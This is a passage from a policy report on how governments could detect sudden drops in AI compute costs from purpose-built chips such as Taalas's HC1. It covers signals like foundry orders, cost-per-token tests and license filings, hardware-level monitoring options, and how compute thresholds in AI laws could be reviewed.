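Announcements are the easiest sign to follow. Taalas unveiled its hardwired chip in February 2026 and AMD completed its purchase of the technology in November, so officials had at least nine months to study it before a large company could sell it widely. Google, by contrast, started using its first TPU in 2015 but didn't publish detailed measurements until 2017. Announcements also tend to show a chip at its best, as Taalas's did, and a regulator who reacted to every one would soon lose credibility.

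Orders are harder to exaggerate because somebody has to pay for them. Preparing a chip design for an advanced factory takes about six months, and TSMC would know the customer, the size of the chip and the number of wafers long before anyone could buy a token generated by the chip. TSMC treats this information as confidential, so a government would need a legal right to ask for it. Memory orders are a good guide to ordinary accelerators, but a chip like the HC1 would not show up in memory orders or in orders at the most advanced factories.

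Tests of cost per token give a later warning but measure the fall in cost more directly. A tester has to keep the model and the quality of its answers fixed, or better algorithms will obscure the effect of the hardware. The tests also have to cover both one user and many. Testers can sometimes identify unusual hardware from outside, much as Monero's observers did. A service that sends one user 16,000 tokens a second from an 8-billion-parameter model is almost certainly not using ordinary GPUs. But the operator can slow its answers down, and outside testers have no access to a model that a government agency runs for itself.

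Rental prices are the least reliable sign that a new chip has lowered costs, because a shortage like the one in 2026 can raise them even while production costs fall. They are more useful for applying a law with a dollar threshold, since they show what a training run would cost at the time.

Epoch AI's estimates cover shipments, total computing capacity and price-performance. Of the six signals, they would have been the most useful before the factoring records of 2026, because they track the growing stock of GPUs. But they depend on public information, and such figures can be quite wrong for a single company. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that outsiders had overestimated its training compute.

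The government learns from license filings who wants which chips, and the November 2026 rule on remote access will extend these filings to more data centers. The filings cover only chips that are already controlled, so sales of the H20 generated no applications until April 2025. The H20's data sheet would have been a better warning because it listed the chip's memory bandwidth.

### Measurements governments could require

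Most of these signals come from outside the data centers where the work happens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware, and rated how close each is to being usable. It found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers to report their own training compute, with no independent technical way to check the figures.

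The simplest measure is to use the records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as chip-hours, chip types and power use. Ansari rates this as possible now, though the records leave out companies that own their hardware. Software can also recognize AI training from patterns in power, network traffic and memory use. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A classifier that has learned how GPUs behave might also miss training on a new kind of chip that barely uses external memory, even if the customer isn't trying to hide it.

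Electricity meters have a similar limitation. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. On hardware ten times as efficient, the same run would draw 15 kilowatts, about as much as ten portable heaters. Even at 150 kilowatts, a meter alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

The most direct measure would be a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts its operations. The extra circuits in one proposal would take up less than 1% of an H100, and engineers could adapt the counters the H100 already has for its own use. But Ansari rates secure metering as still in need of research. He cites an estimate of five and a half to eight years to develop it and get it into enough chips, with the last four years spent on adoption, while Taalas says it can put a new model into silicon in two months. Meters on Nvidia's GPUs would not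 help with another manufacturer's chip unless the law required that company to install them too.

Ansari's later paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), covers inference, which the training thresholds ignore. It found that 15 of 20 measures already have a commercial technology behind them, though this does not mean governments can rely on them yet. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself, and measures that depend on a cloud company become ineffective when people run open-weight models on their own machines. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment. A second person independently rated seven of the measures and gave the same rating on five.

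Regulators could notice a fall in cost from cloud companies' records without reading customers' requests. They would need only the number of tokens a company produced with a given model and the electricity used to produce them. In the earlier example of 100 users, an H100 at its rated 700 watts produces about 77 million tokens per kilowatt-hour from an 8-billion-parameter model. The HC1, at 250 watts, would produce about 245 million. A jump of that size in a company's figures would give officials a reason to ask what hardware it had installed.

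### What a working review needs

A review needs a trigger, the data to reach a conclusion, and an authority that can change the rule. Existing arrangements differ in which of these they handle well.

| Arrangement | What starts a review | Data available | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's key lengths | dates set years in advance | published research | NIST |
| EU AI Act | the Commission's judgment that an update is necessary | public evidence and access to developers' models | the Commission, subject to objection |
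| California's SB 53 | a yearly deadline | recent evidence and advice from outsiders | the legislature |
| US chip export rules | no fixed trigger | license filings and intelligence | the Commerce Department |

Yearly reviews are enough for gradual progress. If chips improve by 49% a year, a tenfold safety margin lasts nearly six years, which leaves time for several reviews. But a purpose-built chip could use up that margin the day after a report is published. Regulators therefore also need a trigger for an early review, such as an independent test showing that a fixed model costs a third of the amount expected from the trend. A threefold drop equals almost three years of ordinary progress in chips, so normal variation would rarely set off the trigger. If the test allowed the model to change, the 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices would set it off about every five months, and officials would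 learn to ignore it.

The EU has made the most progress on data. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to leading models, although its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission cannot learn what new chips cost from access to models, and the manufacturers who know are mostly outside Europe. A reviewer could rely less on them by estimating, as Lenstra did, the cost on the best hardware that someone could plausibly build, including paper designs such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences' hardwired system. It would have to treat such designs with caution, since TWIRL has remained a paper design since 2003.

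Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how quickly regulators can legally act. The Commerce Department restricted the H20 with a letter to Nvidia. In California, a recommendation in January 2027 would still need a bill, which would ordinarily take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. Six months' notice from a factory order would therefore be enough for the Commerce Department but not for California. However, officials who can change a threshold by letter can also do so under pressure from a company or another government, and developers need some stability to plan a training run.

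NIST's schedule partly avoids this conflict because the change happens by default. A key length expires on a known date unless officials extend it, whereas the thresholds in AI laws stay in force until somebody changes them. Legislators could give a threshold an expiry date too, and write its replacement into the law in advance. They would first have to agree on whether the number should go up or down, which has divided European governments.
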